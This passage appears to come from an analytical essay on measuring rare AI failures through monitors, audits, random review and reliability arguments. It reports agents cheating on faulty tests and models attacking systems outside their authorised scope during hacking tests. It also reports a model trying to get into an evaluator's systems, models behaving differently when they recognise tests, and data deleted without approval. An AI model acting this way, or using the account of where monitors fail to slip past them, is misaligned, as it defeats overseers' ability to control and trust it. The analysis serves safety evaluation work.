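The results may not generalise far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On a second network problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If those cases were 14 problems tried six times each, as in most of the experiments, the upper limit on its cheating rate is between 3.5% and 19%, depending on how alike the repeats are.

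### Failures that the score ranks low

A tail statistic can detect only failures that its score ranks high. If an agent politely and competently deletes a company's backups, a grader for toxic language will give its messages ordinary scores. The failure is then in the bulk, and changing the threshold won't find it.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a good score on one test may not carry over to a related danger. OpenAI built the first after an incident of severe misbehaviour by earlier models that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test set a hard or impossible hacking task and checked whether the model attacked systems outside its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a new test for attacks on outside open-source software during a simulated hacking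 exercise. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

One remedy is to use several scores, but this lowers power if the number of flags must stay the same. Suppose reviewers can handle a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, harmless scores are standard normal, and a dangerous interaction averages 5 on the one score that detects it. With a single score, the threshold is 4.26 and the power is 77%. If 11 scores divide the permitted false positives equally, the threshold rises to 4.77 and the power falls to 59%. With 100 scores, the power is 42%. This is a moderate loss for covering many more kinds of failure. OpenAI raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11, but someone still has to think of each category.

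In open-ended auditing, an auditor, often another language model, puts the model in varied situations and looks for anything worrying, without a fixed list of categories. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. Each session requires a whole investigation, so audits are far smaller than replays of ordinary traffic. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, finding no failures in 1,150 of them would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 380 on the failure rate. Auditors also deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so their findings show which failures are possible and what to write graders for, but not how common those failures are.

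Random review of ordinary traffic does measure how often failures occur, because reviewers read interactions regardless of their scores. If they read a random 10% of unflagged interactions and find three failures, the monitor has probably missed about 30. Vaid used this check, with language models reading every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. Using models as readers keeps the cost down, but they can miss the same failures as the monitor.

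Human review takes much longer as failures become rarer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 failure, reviewers must read about 30,000 interactions. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. For a one-in-a-million failure, it is over a century's work. Random review therefore suits new failures that are fairly common. It will probably miss a failure that is both new and very rare, which will then be found only through a lucky audit or an incident.

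### New users, new tools and recognised tests

A clean test limits the rate only for the kinds of interaction it contained. Suppose a share δ of later interactions is of a new kind, because the model has gained a tool or attracted different users. After n clean tests, the highest overall rate the data can't exclude is about

3/n + δ.

The first term comes from the rule of three, and the second allows for the possibility that every new interaction is dangerous. Three million clean tests give a limit of one in a million if nothing changes. If 1 in 1,000 later interactions is new, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,000. This is very pessimistic, since new uses are rarely dangerous every time, but justifying a lower limit takes evidence other than the test results or a curve fitted to their tail.

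Changes in the proportions of known kinds of interaction are easier to handle. Suppose 300,000 clean tests included 15,000 agent runs, or 5%. The limit for agent runs alone is 1 in 5,000. If their share of traffic grows to 30%, they could contribute up to 6 dangerous interactions in 100,000, compared with the unadjusted limit of 1 in 100,000 for all traffic. A developer can recalculate such limits from the test records. For new tools, it is safest to release them to a few users first and start a separate count.

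A model that recognises tests can behave differently in testing and in use, even when the prompts look the same. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. The benchmark measures how well models recognise tests when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

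Signs of test recognition have become more common in models' unprompted reasoning. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, it found these signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. So replaying real tasks no longer avoids test recognition as well as it did with GPT-5.2. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

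Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress remarks about being tested, after which the model misbehaved more in some tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work on the compliance gap, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes its outputs are being observed and when it believes they are not. Only 5 of 25 models had a gap above 1%. This is reassuring about common behaviours but not about rare ones, because a gap of even half a percentage point is 500 times a rate of 1 in 100,000.

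If a model recognised a random half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, the measured rate would be half the true rate, which is a small error for rare-event estimation. The error would be much larger if the model mainly recognised the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm. If it recognised 99.9% of those, the measured rate would be a thousandth of the true rate.

One reply is to look only at runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

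Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it might have held back if it had believed the targets were real. The institute was still investigating this. It also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their scope.

### A first irreversible act

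Some harms are severe enough that a single occurrence matters, and until it happens the count is zero. The chance of seeing no events in 10 million interactions is 99% if the true rate is one in a billion and 99.999% if it is one in a trillion, so a count of zero barely helps distinguish the two rates. Over the next billion interactions, the expected number of events is 1 at the first rate and 0.001 at the second.

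Engineers who certify aircraft and railway software have faced this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test justifies someone in believing. For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

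t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of lasting another t₀ hours is therefore 50%, so a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. If the same formula is applied to interactions, 10 million without a failure would give only a 1% chance of getting through the next billion without one. The formula treats very high failure rates as no less plausible than low ones before testing starts, so the 1% figure is not a forecast of disaster. It means that confidence in a very low failure rate must come mostly from sources other than the test.

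Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that, for a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Their argument allows for exceptions, since a system that rarely receives inputs in use but processes each one quickly can be tested in a feasible time. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

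Testing time is less of a problem for language models, because a developer can run huge numbers of copies at once. But those copies may all be tested in the same few situations, and someone still has to judge the outputs. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether an answer is right often makes testing a program much slower than running it.

Fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults get fixed first, so each later fix improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Likewise, clean tests of a model no longer fully apply once it is retrained.

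Near misses can help, but less than they seem to. The probability of a catastrophe that passes through a near miss is

P(near miss) × P(catastrophe | near miss).

Suppose a billion interactions contain 1,000 near misses and no catastrophe. The near-miss rate is one in a million, and the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is at most about 3 in 1,000, so the catastrophe rate is at most about 3 in a billion. The rule of three gives the same limit from the billion interactions alone. Counting near misses lowers the limit only if the developer separately tests how often they become catastrophes, for instance by restarting 30,000 simulated runs from near-miss states. If the runs were independent and none ended in catastrophe, the limit would fall to about 1 in 10 billion. That limit would not cover catastrophes that happen without a near miss.

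A single near miss can nevertheless show that a kind of behaviour is possible. AISI, the UK institute, describes a hacking test that someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it disproved any assumption that the model would stay inside the test. After disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A few incidents can justify a change like that without providing a numerical rate.

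Milder versions of a behaviour are much more common than severe ones, but their rate may not predict how often the severe ones occur. In OpenAI's replay, 13.62% of Astra's runs had flags at severity 1 or 2, 0.063% had flags at severity 3 or above, and none reached severity 4. The second rate is about 217 times lower than the first, and another drop of that size would put severity 4 at about 1 in 350,000 runs. But there is no reason why the rate of severity 3 should predict the rate of severity 4. Severity 3 covers acts such as deleting data without approval, usually out of eagerness to finish the task, whereas severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan. The absence of severity 4 flags in the replay only bounds their rate below about 1 in 18,000. A model that behaved well until one particular opportunity arose would produce neither milder versions nor near misses.

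Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being that dependable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume in a safety case that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. If a model attempted an irreversible act once in a million opportunities, and a separate lock failed to stop one attempt in 10,000, the act would succeed once in 10 billion opportunities.

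As with two-stage monitoring, multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence when failure rates are this low. A second language model is therefore a poor lock, because it may fail on the same inputs as the first. A missing permission, or a delay during which a person can cancel the act, has less in common with the model and is less likely to fail at the same time.
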